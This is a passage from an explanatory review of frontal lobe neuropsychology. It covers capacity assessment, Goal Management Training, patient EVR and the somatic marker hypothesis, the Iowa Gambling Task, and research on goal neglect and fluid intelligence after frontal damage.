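The paradox can affect whether someone gets care. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows others to make a decision for a person who cannot make it because of an impairment of the mind or brain. Assessors ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. A patient may refuse a carer after explaining convincingly that he will eat properly and pay his bills, and then do neither. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) cites a warning by George and Gilbert that professionals may wrongly judge such people capable of assessing their own need for care, and so leave them without support.

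A clinical psychologist quoted in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* (2024) said that good test results can make it harder for an assessor to argue that someone cannot weigh up a decision, even if people who know the patient can see the difficulty. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022) described patients who could "talk a good game" but did not follow through. Several recommended finding out how the person manages in daily life and raising it with them at the interview. They also found it useful to compare the person's decisions with earlier ones. One patient with Huntington's disease, for example, had always been meticulous but began to make reckless decisions about fire safety at home.

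Assessors may also wrongly conclude that a person lacks capacity. Many healthy people fail to do what they say they will, and the Act does not let assessors treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. A missed meal or an unpaid bill matters to the assessment if it shows that the person could not use the relevant information when making the decision.

The research behind these concerns is thin. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Six of the seven case studies dated from before 2000, and many newer articles were opinion pieces that cited the same few old cases or one another. They accept that the problem is real and that assessments need to improve, but they question whether there is enough evidence to justify changing the law.

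### Training people to stop and check

If patients fail because nobody reminds them of the plan, they might do better by learning to remind themselves. Goal Management Training, which the psychologist Ian Robertson developed in the 1990s, is based on this idea. *Rehabilitation of executive functioning* (Levine, Robertson and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a woman who starts tidying her flat for visitors, finds a letter from a friend and spends an hour writing a reply. The training teaches people to stop what they are doing, define the main task, list the steps, learn them, and keep checking whether they are still on course. If they are not, they stop and go through the process again.

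Levine and colleagues tested a one-hour version of the training in 30 people who had been hospitalised with head injuries three to four years earlier. Half had the training, and the others practised reading mirror-reversed text and tracing a star in a mirror. Everyone did three paper tasks before and after. In one, they studied rules for marking a list of people by age and sex, then applied the rules from memory.

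The trained group made far fewer errors on this task afterwards, while the others made slightly more. On a proofreading task, the trained group did about as well as before and the others got worse. The published statistics imply that the changes in the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on each of these tasks, a large effect. Both groups improved about equally on a third task, which asked questions about a seating plan. The trained group also worked more slowly afterwards, so they may mainly have learned to take more care. The experiment could not show whether the effects lasted beyond the session. Levine and colleagues also gave a longer version of the training to a woman who had had encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and wanted to get better at preparing meals. She improved, both by her own account and when the researchers watched her cook.

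*A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* reports a later trial with a longer follow-up. Tornås and colleagues gave the training to 33 adults with long-standing brain injuries and educational talks to 37 others. The trained group improved on tasks that required control of attention and reported fewer everyday problems, with the strongest effects six months after the course. But from the fourth session on, participants also received text messages with the word "STOP". To use the training alone, a person has to remember to stop, and these patients have trouble remembering exactly this kind of delayed intention. The messages reminded them to stop, so some of the benefit may have come from the reminders.

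Researchers have since tried the training in people with psychosis or at risk of it. *A randomized controlled trial of Goal Management Training for executive functioning* (2022) compared 39 people who had five weeks of small-group training with 42 on a waiting list. The trained group reported a greater improvement in their executive functions, and the difference remained six months later (r = 0.37, a moderate effect). However, both groups improved on objective measures. People who know they have been treated may also rate themselves more favourably than people still waiting, so the training may have changed participants' opinion of their organisational skills more than the skills themselves.

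## Patient EVR: superior intelligence and failed decisions

Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patient EVR in 1985. He was a successful accountant, known as a careful man, until a large tumour grew beneath his frontal lobes. When he was 35, surgeons removed it and the brain tissue it had damaged, including much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. He then failed for years at decisions about work, money and marriage, a broader problem than the trouble the patients in Lamb's Conduit Street had with an afternoon's errands.

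Loring and Meador report that EVR went back to work after three months, but soon left to join a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had fired. He lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him because he was late and disorganised. His wife of many years left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. His next idea was to drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home, and he hoped that a socialite 14 years older than him would marry him and back the business.

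Small decisions could take him as long as large ones. Before buying something minor, he compared brands, prices and ways of paying for it. Shaving and washing his hair sometimes took all day. He would not throw away dead houseplants, old phone books or any of his five broken television sets.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio gives a fuller account of a man he calls Elliot, who is almost certainly EVR because their histories and test results match so closely. At work, EVR understood a client's documents and knew how to sort them. But he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance, or he might stop sorting and read one document for the rest of the day.

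Officials refused him disability benefits. Several professionals had found his mental abilities intact, which suggested that he was lazy at best and faking at worst. One assessment blamed emotional problems and recommended psychotherapy, which didn't help. He got his benefits back after Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his failures.

### EVR's test results

Two years after the operation, EVR's verbal IQ was 120, higher than about 90% of people his age. His IQ on the practical tasks was 108, higher than about 70%, so only his verbal IQ was clearly superior. He scored 140 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Loring and Meador give no scores from before the tumour, and a man with his career may once have scored above 108 on the practical tasks.

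He also did well on tests that often reveal frontal damage. He completed all six rules of the card sorting test in 70 cards. On another test, he gave reasonable estimates of figures that nobody knows offhand, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. A standard personality questionnaire showed nothing unusual.

Damasio and his colleagues then wondered whether EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. Jeffrey Saver put social problems to him in five tests, four of them in words and one in cartoons:

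- He suggested ways to stop a husband or wife from getting angry about a broken flowerpot, and thought of as many good ones as healthy people did.
- He described what might happen after a bank teller handed over too much money, and considered the consequences more often than healthy people did.
- He explained how someone who had moved to a new neighbourhood could have made friends there.
- He picked the most likely outcome of social scenes in cartoons as well as healthy people did.
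- He decided whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and justified his answer at a level of moral reasoning that most men of his age do not reach.

After listing many workable options in one session, EVR smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio pointed out that most of these tests did not require EVR to choose. No one responded to his suggestions during the tests either, whereas in real life a spouse or business partner reacts and the problem changes.

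EVR may have been unusually good at thinking of workable responses to everyday problems. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) cites a study in which patients with ventromedial damage thought of fewer such responses to situations like being unable to pay a restaurant bill. Some patients may therefore choose badly partly because they think of fewer good options.

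EVR's damage was unusually extensive because it affected the lower and inner parts of the left frontal lobe but also destroyed the white matter in the core of the right one, so much of the cortex on that side no longer worked. Evidence that the ventromedial region in particular matters for decisions therefore has to come from groups of patients.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio eventually noticed that EVR described the ruin of his life as calmly as if it had happened to someone else. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, EVR said subjects that used to stir strong feelings in him no longer did. Damasio suspected that the loss of feeling and the bad decisions were connected.

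In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes how the connection might work. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from experience, that marks an option as good or bad. Suppose a man lent money to a charming but unreliable friend and never got it back. He felt sick and his heart pounded. According to the hypothesis, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state, while other parts of his cortex store the facts.

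Years later, a similar person offers the man a business partnership. While he thinks about the possible profit and the partner's record, the stored link activates the amygdala and other structures that produce emotional responses, and these partly recreate the old bodily state. His heart may speed up, or the brain areas that sense the body may behave as if it had, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.

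The unpleasant state coincides with the thought of the partnership and marks it as bad. The man may notice a bad feeling, or the signal may influence him without his awareness. Either way, he can reject the offer quickly and save his reasoning for better ones. If he had six options with five possible outcomes each, he would have 30 combinations to consider, but only ten if markers ruled out four options.

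Someone without these signals still knows the facts, but no option seems much better or worse than the others. He has to compare the options by logic, which is slow and may leave out what he learned from experience. This could explain why EVR took so long over small purchases. Damasio thought that the same loss could also lead to random or impulsive choices, which would explain the building partnership. But a hypothesis that allows for both endless deliberation and rashness is hard to test, because it does not predict which will occur.

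Damasio and his colleagues found some support by measuring skin conductance, the same rough measure of emotion used in the handgrip experiment. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises and deep breaths, but not to disturbing pictures. But the researchers had chosen patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so the experiment could not show how often such damage causes both problems. Later results are mixed. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported normal emotions when researchers tried to change their mood, and another in which they felt normal regret after losing a gamble.

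### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa wanted a test that patients like EVR would fail. They published the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player does not know the pattern of penalties or that the game will end after 100 cards.

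Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as decks C and D, but their penalties over the first ten cards are five times as large in total.

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Total won on ten cards | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Penalties | $1,250, in five parts | $1,250, all at once | $250, in five parts | $250, all at once |
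| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

At this rate, a player would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan, by drawing 100 cards from the bad decks, and win $2,500 by drawing 100 from the good decks. Players cannot easily keep count of four decks at once. The Iowa group asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not work out the net result for each deck.

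The first experiment compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually came to prefer the good ones, and stuck to them from about halfway through. The patients kept choosing mainly from the bad decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

In a second experiment, the researchers recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to respond in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients showed no response before choosing, though their skin reacted normally when they lost money. Damasio's hypothesis predicts this pattern.

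### Whether players know which decks are better

Damasio believed that the warning skin responses began before players had any idea which decks were bad, which would mean the body was guiding them before they consciously knew. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with healthy players and questioned them in more detail. The players could identify the better decks earlier than the Iowa group had thought, before the stage at which the warning responses had appeared. They also identified the better decks more reliably than they chose them. If so, conscious knowledge could explain their good choices, and the skin responses might result from that knowledge.

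Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. The critics therefore could not show whether a person's knowledge or bodily response came first. Bechara and colleagues added that the hypothesis covers both conscious and unconscious processes that come between knowing and acting. In their 1997 experiment, some patients had worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

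The reply is a partial concession, because it no longer matters much whether the signals come before knowledge. But the objection leaves EVR's problem unexplained. He could say what a sensible person would do, yet he did something else. Showing that healthy players know the right answer does not explain why patients who know it fail to use it.

### Changing one's mind after a loss

The game may also test reversal learning, which is simpler than bodily signals. To succeed, the player has to stop choosing a deck that has been paying well. In the original order of the cards, deck B has no penalty until the ninth card. After eight cards the player is $800 up, and deck B looks like the best in the game. The ninth card wins $100 and costs $1,250, which leaves the player $350 down. Schneider and Koenigs cite several studies in which patients with ventromedial damage were bad at reversal learning.

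In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks began losing money early. Patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people, which is strong evidence that much of their failure on the original version came from trouble reversing an early preference. This may not explain all of it, because in a different two-deck task described by Schneider and Koenigs, patients had trouble both learning which deck was better and switching later.

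Damasio's group had also tested a version of the game with up-front penalties and unpredictable rewards. The patients still chose the decks that were worse in the long run, which suggests that they were neither too fond of rewards nor indifferent to penalties. This result is weaker evidence against the reversal explanation, because a deck that starts with heavy penalties but pays well later also requires players to reverse their initial preference.

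The reversal explanation may also be compatible with Damasio's. A player who has just lost $1,250 might switch because the thought of deck B now makes them uneasy, and Damasio would call this unease a somatic marker. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show that patients fail to switch even when their bodies respond normally to the deck that has turned bad.

### Damage elsewhere in the brain

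Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can also do badly at the gambling task, and Fellows and Farah's dorsolateral patients did so even with the rearranged cards. Someone who can't keep track of recent wins and losses may choose badly regardless of their emotions, so a low score is not enough to identify the impairment.

The best reply is a study of 344 people with brain damage, which compared the sites of their injuries with their scores on the gambling task and on executive tests. Low gambling scores were linked most strongly to ventromedial damage, while poor executive scores were linked to damage in the dorsolateral and anterior cingulate cortex. Schneider and Koenigs conclude that the ventromedial region has a distinctive role in the gambling task, even though other injuries can also affect performance. This supports the idea that the region helps people judge what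 options are worth, but does not show that it does so through bodily signals.

Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence point out in *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006) that the hypothesis depends heavily on this one task. Schneider and Koenigs call it one of the most influential theories of the region, but list two things it does not explain. Patients with ventromedial damage also have unusual memory problems, such as false memories, in tests that involve neither emotion nor choice. And many become angry and frustrated more easily than before, although the hypothesis is about missing emotional signals. EVR, however, rarely got angry, and his anger passed at once.

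There is therefore good evidence that ventromedial damage makes people worse at judging what options are worth, but the more specific claim that they lack signals from the body remains unproven.

### Phineas Gage

Damasio presented EVR as a modern counterpart of Phineas Gage, the most famous patient with frontal damage. Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron bar through his skull. His doctor, John Harlow, reported soon afterwards that Gage's memory was perfect but that he would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined Gage and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind".

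For twenty years most doctors believed Bigelow. Loring and Meador report that 11 of the 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868 relied on Bigelow's version. In 1868 Harlow published the description the case is now known for. Gage had become rude, obstinate and changeable, made many plans and dropped them, and could not get his old job back. Doctors who had used Gage to argue that people could lose part of the frontal lobes without harm then had to explain why his character had changed.

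Gage later held jobs for years, contrary to the usual story of his ruin. Harlow also recorded that he worked in a stable in New Hampshire for about a year and a half, then spent about seven years in Chile looking after horses and driving coaches. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan has argued that Gage must have recovered much of his self-control to do this work, since a coach driver had to keep to a timetable and deal with passengers. Harlow's harsher description may apply mainly to the first years after the accident.

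Gage never took an intelligence test, and nobody examined his brain after he died. A 1994 computer reconstruction placed the damage in both frontal lobes, while a 2004 reconstruction placed it only in the left. Harlow gave the year of Gage's death as 1861, but funeral records show 1860. Gage's case is too uncertain to confirm anything about EVR, though his years in Chile are a reason to doubt that frontal damage always prevents steady work.

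### Wants that did not add up to a plan

EVR wanted a business, a wife and an income, and he pursued them without prompting, whereas KD never even set up his music system. But EVR chose a business partner who was likely to lose him his money, and he spent so many hours on one document that he lost the job that paid for everything else.

Experiments with similar patients suggest one reason. In a study cited by Schneider and Koenigs, people with ventromedial damage gave less weight than others to rewards they would have to wait for. Researchers often describe this with the formula

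present value = reward / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* is a measure of impatience. Suppose someone can have $40 now or $100 in six months. If *k* is 0.1 per month, the later sum is worth 100 / 1.6 = $62.50 to them now, and they wait. If *k* is 0.5, it is worth only 100 / 4 = $25, and they take the $40. The second person wants money just as much and can do the same sums. When researchers asked patients to imagine events in their own future, the events they described were also closer to the present than those described by other people.

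EVR could also spend hours on a purchase that brought him no quick reward, so impatience does not explain everything. Unstable preferences might explain more of his behaviour. Patients with ventromedial damage are more likely than others to prefer A to B and B to C, but then choose C over A. Someone with such preferences could deliberate for a long time without deciding, or make a choice that conflicts with an earlier one.

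EVR's drive was not entirely normal. He needed prompting to get started in the morning, and his flattened feelings resembled those of some apathetic patients. His habit of losing sight of the main task was similar to the trouble Shallice and Burgess's patients had switching between errands. Damasio allowed that a subtle weakness in holding options in mind might be part of the problem. But EVR did far too much on his own initiative for a general loss of drive to explain how he lost his savings.

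## Goal neglect and the loss of fluid intelligence

EVR's superior verbal IQ and the high scores of the three patients who failed at their errands in Lamb's Conduit Street all came from the Wechsler scales, which depend heavily on old knowledge. If frontal damage mainly harms the ability to solve new problems, such patients could have lost a good deal of intelligence with little effect on these scores.

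The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues tested this idea in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995), which examined patients whose Wechsler IQs were still superior after frontal damage. On a conventional test of fluid intelligence, these patients showed losses of 20 to 60 points. The sample was tiny. According to *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, it included three patients with frontal damage and five with damage elsewhere, and only the frontal patients did much worse on Cattell's Culture Fair test than on the Wechsler scale.

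Baddeley and Duncan's progress report from about 1991, in *The central executive component of working memory*, gives the scores of three patients whom Duncan tested with Burgess. They are probably the same people. All three had major frontal damage and obvious behavioural problems.

| Patient | Age | Side of frontal damage | Wechsler IQ | Culture Fair IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | Left | 126 | 87 |
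| B | 29 | Both | 130 | 109 |
| C | 52 | Left | 128 | 99 |

The average gap is 30 points. Part of it would appear even without brain damage, because people selected for very high scores on one test usually score closer to average on another. If the two tests correlate at 0.7, healthy people with a Wechsler IQ of 128 would average about 120 on the Culture Fair (100 + 0.7 × 28). These patients averaged 98, so most of the gap needs another explanation. The gaps in the table range from 21 to 39 points, so the 1995 figure of up to 60 probably comes from a different comparison, perhaps with healthy people of similar Wechsler IQ.

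Duncan's group had chosen these patients for their high IQs, so their results don't show how common such a loss is. In the same progress report, the group also described a more representative sample of seven people with head injuries, whom it had not selected for IQ. It matched each patient with two or three healthy people of the same age, sex and social background who did equally well on a reading test. The patients averaged 11 points lower than their matches on the Culture Fair, though one of the seven did slightly better.

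Two tests of the same general factor can disagree this much because they measure it in different ways. The Wechsler scale averages many small tests that each depend only weakly on *g*, much as averaging a hundred rough guesses can produce a good estimate. The Culture Fair uses a few kinds of problem that each depend heavily on *g*. In healpthy people the two methods give similar answers, but after an injury old knowledge can keep the Wechsler score high. Duncan and colleagues drew from this the bold conclusion that *g* may largely reflect the work of the frontal lobes.

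### Knowing a rule without following it

The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When the light came on, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. Alan Baddeley described a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out, he agreed that he was not supposed to but carried on. Similarly, Lhermitte's patients repeated his instruction not to use the objects and then used them.

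Duncan calls this goal neglect, which means failing to act on a task rule that one understands and can repeat. Doctors saw it only now and then, so he designed a task that would produce it more often. Pairs of letters or digits appear side by side on a screen, each for a fifth of a second, with a gap of another fifth before the next. The person has to follow three rules:

- Read the letters aloud and ignore the digits.
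- Start on the side given by the opening instruction, "watch left" or "watch right".
- When a plus or minus sign appears near the end, watch the right side after a plus and the left side after a minus.

Suppose the opening instruction is to watch the right. The letter pairs X E, B C, H A, L Q and T M then appear, mixed with pairs of digits, and the person should say "E, C, A, Q, M". Next come a minus sign, a pair of digits and the letter pairs N F and R Y. The correct ending is "N, R", the letters on the left. Someone who neglects the third rule stays on the right and says "F, Y". The sequence takes about six seconds.

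Baddeley and Duncan report that 15 of 90 healthy adults ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. They had not forgotten the rule, since everyone stated it correctly both before and after the task. Two pieces of paper marked PLUS and MINUS also lay on the appropriate sides of the table.

People who neglected the sign also tended to have low fluid intelligence. Failure was almost certain among those more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair test, and nobody more than one above average failed. Few people were at either extreme, though, and the overall correlation between failing and Culture Fair errors was only 0.38. In 41 people in their sixties it was 0.54, whereas failing had almost no correlation with vocabulary (0.05).

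The task also separated the patients with head injuries from healthy people. Five of the seven ignored the sign throughout the first block. Low fluid intelligence may explain most of these failures, but probably not all, because one of the five had a Culture Fair IQ of 97, higher than either of the two patients who passed.

Reminders helped people follow the rule. After failing two sets of four trials, a healthy adult had a 6% chance of passing the third set. At the end of the block, the examiner asked everyone to repeat the rule, then asked half of them about the sign after each later trial, and the chance of passing rose to 40%. In the older group, everyone eventually succeeded when the examiner pointed out each mistake, and people who had followed the rule once rarely neglected it afterwards.

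Reminders worked here much as prompts do in auto-activation deficit. But people who neglected the sign still watched the screen and read out letters trial after trial, and failed to act on only one of the rules. A general lack of drive would not explain why they neglected that rule in particular.

### Too many rules to set up

Duncan first explained neglect as a competition between goals. At any moment, a person's surroundings, current aims and instructions prompt different actions, and the person has to act on the most important. For example, someone who goes into the kitchen to make breakfast should change plans if the cat has just let a live bird loose there. In neglect, the person remembers an instruction, but it has too little weight to prevail over competing goals.

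An experiment in the progress report suggested that the order of instructions matters. Dots sometimes appeared above or below the letters, and people had to press a key for each dot. Those who heard about the dots before the letter task missed an average of 3.2 dots in the first block. Those who heard about them afterwards missed 6.6, and their misses were much more closely related to low fluid intelligence (a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.12). Each group had only about 19 people.

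In 2008 Duncan's group proposed a fuller account, in which people who hear instructions build a mental model of the task's facts, rules and requirements. The model has limited room, so as the instructions grow, its parts compete and the weaker ones may drop out. People with high fluid intelligence can build larger or better organised models.

This account predicts that people will neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain other rules, even ones they never have to use. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) describes the experiment that tested this prediction. Each screen showed two digits, usually inside coloured shapes. Participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, and do nothing if they matched in both or neither. Half of the participants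 also learned to add the digits whenever they appeared without shapes, but the experimenter then told this group that no such trials would occur.

Both groups therefore did the same task, but those who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the others. A common mistake was to treat a match in both colour and form as a match in only one. By contrast, making one part of a task more demanding while people were doing it did not make them neglect another part. Neglect depended more on the number of rules people had to take in beforehand than on how hard they had to work during the task.

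Bhandari and Duncan gave people tasks with two separate parts, and added rules either to the same part as the critical rule or to the other part. Neglect increased only when the extra rules belonged to the same part, which revised the idea that neglect depends on the total number of rules. Neglect also developed over the first few attempts, as people tried to put the instructions into practice, so they had not simply lost the rule while listening. The extra rule in the 2008 experiment involved the same digits as the others, which may be why people could not keep it separate.

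On this revised account, people manage complicated activities by dividing them into parts. Someone who drives to work finds the keys, locks the door and walks to the car, and needs to think about only a few things at each stage. A Raven's problem also becomes easier when a person works out the rule for shape, then for size, then for shading. Fluid intelligence may partly consist of skill at dividing new problems this way.

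### How closely neglect follows fluid intelligence

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) compared following rules with more familiar kinds of short-term memory. They taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. How well people followed the rules correlated with their Culture Fair scores at 0.57. The correlations for repeating digits, remembering positions and two other memory tests were lower, from 0.35 to 0.45, although the difference for remembering positions was not statistically significant.

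The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than a quarter of the relevant trials right. By that measure, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of these cases they could still state the rule at the end, so ordinary forgetting may explain the rest. Leaving out the forgotten rules did not change the correlation with fluid intelligence. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between people, leaving about two thirds unexplained.

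Slow thinking is one possible cause of goal neglect. In *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) gave the letter task to 151 younger and 92 older adults across three experiments. Some participants had to learn extra rules. Processing speed was measured by how briefly people could see a cartoon alien and still judge whether its two antennae were the same length. Fluid intelligence only weakly predicted neglect, however many rules people had learned. In older adults, processing speed predicted neglect, and showing the letters faster increased it.

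Slow processing could also explain goal neglect. This is a serious challenge to Duncan's account, because slow people tend to score lower on tests of fluid intelligence and the letters in the task go by very quickly. But speed cannot be the whole explanation. Duncan's older participants all followed the sign at the same pace once someone corrected them. In the 2012 experiment, each display stayed on the screen for two seconds, and neglect was still strongly related to fluid intelligence. Slow processing probably makes neglect more likely in a fast task, and people who are slow to switch sides may depend more on a reminder.

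Attention may matter too. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) cites studies in which inattentive young adults were prone to goal neglect even after researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

### What a fluid loss explains and what it leaves over

If frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence, it should lower scores on nearly every demanding test, including tests of executive functions. A patient might then fail at card sorting without having any particular problem with switching rules. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) investigated this in 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people. Reading tests suggested that both groups originally had average IQs of about 110. On the Culture Fair, the healthy group averaged 104 and the patients 91.

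The researchers then compared patients with healthy people of the same fluid intelligence. Suppose healthy people with a Culture Fair IQ of 105 average 50 points on some test, and those with an IQ of 90 average 44. A patient whose IQ is now 90 and who scores 44 is doing as well as fluid intelligence predicts. If the patient scores 35, something other than fluid intelligence has to account for the nine-point shortfall.

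All 44 patients completed the first stage, which covered card sorting and fluency. Twenty-one of them then took the other tests, along with 25 new healthy people. One of these tests was a longer version of the Hotel task, with five jobs to sample in 15 minutes.

| Test and score | Patients | Healthy people | Significant difference after allowing for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting: errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
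| Letter fluency: words | 34 | 42 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task: good cards minus bad | −1 | 14 | No |
| Hotel task: seconds away from an even split | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Ending a sentence with a word that does not fit (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Tapping after one tap but not after two (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Spotting tactless remarks (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

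Roca and colleagues concluded that a loss of fluid intelligence entirely explained the first three problems. The evidence is good for card sorting, where almost no difference remained after the adjustment. For fluency, the remaining difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and a larger study might have detected it.

Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, found that 39 frontal patients produced 31 words on average, while healthy people produced 50. This difference remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on Raven's Matrices. The patients' slowness on the Stroop test also remained. Both problems were worse after left frontal damage. The location of the injuries could explain why Roca's results were different, because few of Roca's patients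 had much damage in the lower left frontal area that helps to produce speech.

The adjustment also depends on how accurately researchers measure fluid intelligence. Chan's group used only 12 Raven's problems, and a test that short is imprecise. Adjusting for an imprecise measure removes too little of the effect of fluid intelligence, so some of the remaining difference may still come from it. The same doubt applies to the bottom five rows of Roca's table.

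For the Hotel task, though, other results point the same way. Smith and colleagues gave a shorter version to people with brain damage and also found that a loss of fluid intelligence did not explain their difficulties. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, compared 15 people with schizophrenia and 14 healthy people. A measure of general ability accounted for the patients' problems with card sorting and fluency but not with the Hotel task, to which it was almost unrelated (0.05). The measure came from tests of memory, copying and speed, so it was a rough substitute for a proper test of fluid intelligence. The same researchers report that general ability also did not account for multitasking problems in their studies of Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia.

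The gambling task gave less consistent results. Loss of fluid intelligence explained the poor choices of the frontal patients in Roca's 2010 study, but not those of the people with schizophrenia. In the group's other work, patients did worse on the task than their loss of fluid intelligence could explain only when their disease had strongly affected the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that EVR's surgeons had removed. People can evidently fail the task because they lack fluid intelligence or because they have a more specific problem judging what the decks are worth.

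Among patients who did worse than their fluid intelligence predicted, Roca's group found that those with more damage in the front part of the right frontal lobe did worse on the last five tests (a correlation of −0.59). This roughly matches the link between the frontal pole and delayed intentions in Volle and colleagues' study. But the correlation comes from 21 patients, and an earlier comparison of four frontal regions had found no differences.

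### A dispute over location

Duncan's view that *g* largely reflects frontal functions implies that frontal damage should reduce fluid intelligence more than damage elsewhere does. Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008), in *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, found no sign of this. They gave Matrix Reasoning, a Wechsler test in which people complete patterns, to 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 similar patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. The two groups scored about the same, whether the prefrontal damage was dorsolateral, ventromedial or both.

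Tranel and his colleagues allowed that Matrix Reasoning might be a poor measure of fluid intelligence, but the test closely resembles Raven's Matrices, so their result is hard to dismiss on that ground alone. Another limitation is that both groups had brain damage, so if the patients with damage further back had also lost fluid ability, the comparison would have missed a loss in the prefrontal group.

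Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) examined this possibility in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*. Certain areas of the frontal and parietal lobes become active when healthy people solve fluid intelligence problems in a scanner. These areas also respond to many other demanding tasks, so Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. In 80 patients, damage to these areas predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. If that is right, comparing all frontal patients with all other patients mixes people with damaged networks and people with intact ones, so Tranel's group could easily have found no difference.

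A much larger study contradicted both results. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Lisa Cipolotti and her colleagues reported Raven's scores for 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, 146 of them in the frontal lobes, and for 165 healthy people. Only the frontal patients did worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected scores.

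The network result is less decisive than the sample of 227 suggests. Scans were available for 176 patients, and the comparison group was small because only 23 of them had damage that did not reach the network. The study also excluded people with marked language problems, who are more likely to have damage on the left. This could have removed some of the worst affected patients with left frontal damage and made the right side look more important.

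A more recent study from the same hospital, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), again points to the right side of the brain. The researchers tested 247 patients on two new sets of problems as well as Raven's Matrices. In one set, people chose which of two groups of numbers followed the same abstract rule as an example. In the other, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For instance, if Sarah is smarter than Diane and Sarah is smarter than Heather, it doesn't follow that Diane is smarter than Heather.

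Patients with right frontal damage were worse than those with left frontal damage at finding the shared rule. They were also worse at recognising when a question had no definite answer, but not at answering questions that did have one. The same right frontal network appeared to matter for both tests and for Raven's. Many of the researchers from the 2022 study also worked on this one, so an independent group still needs to confirm the result.

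Of these researchers, only Tranel's group found no link between frontal damage and fluid intelligence. The others disagree about which frontal areas matter and whether parietal areas matter too. The average loss is much smaller than Duncan's first three cases suggested. Chan and colleagues' frontal patients scored about half a standard deviation (about seven IQ points) below healthy people on Raven's, and patients with left and right damage did not differ significantly.

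### Stimulating the frontal lobes

If a weak frontal system causes goal neglect, strengthening it might reduce neglect. Arabacı and colleagues tried this in 26 healthy adults aged 19 to 35, applying magnetic pulses over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for 20 minutes. On another day, the participants had a sham session with the coil tilted so that it did not stimulate the brain. After real stimulation, they neglected the sign in the letter task less often than after the sham. They also did better on a memory task in which they had to say whether each letter matched the one three places earlier.

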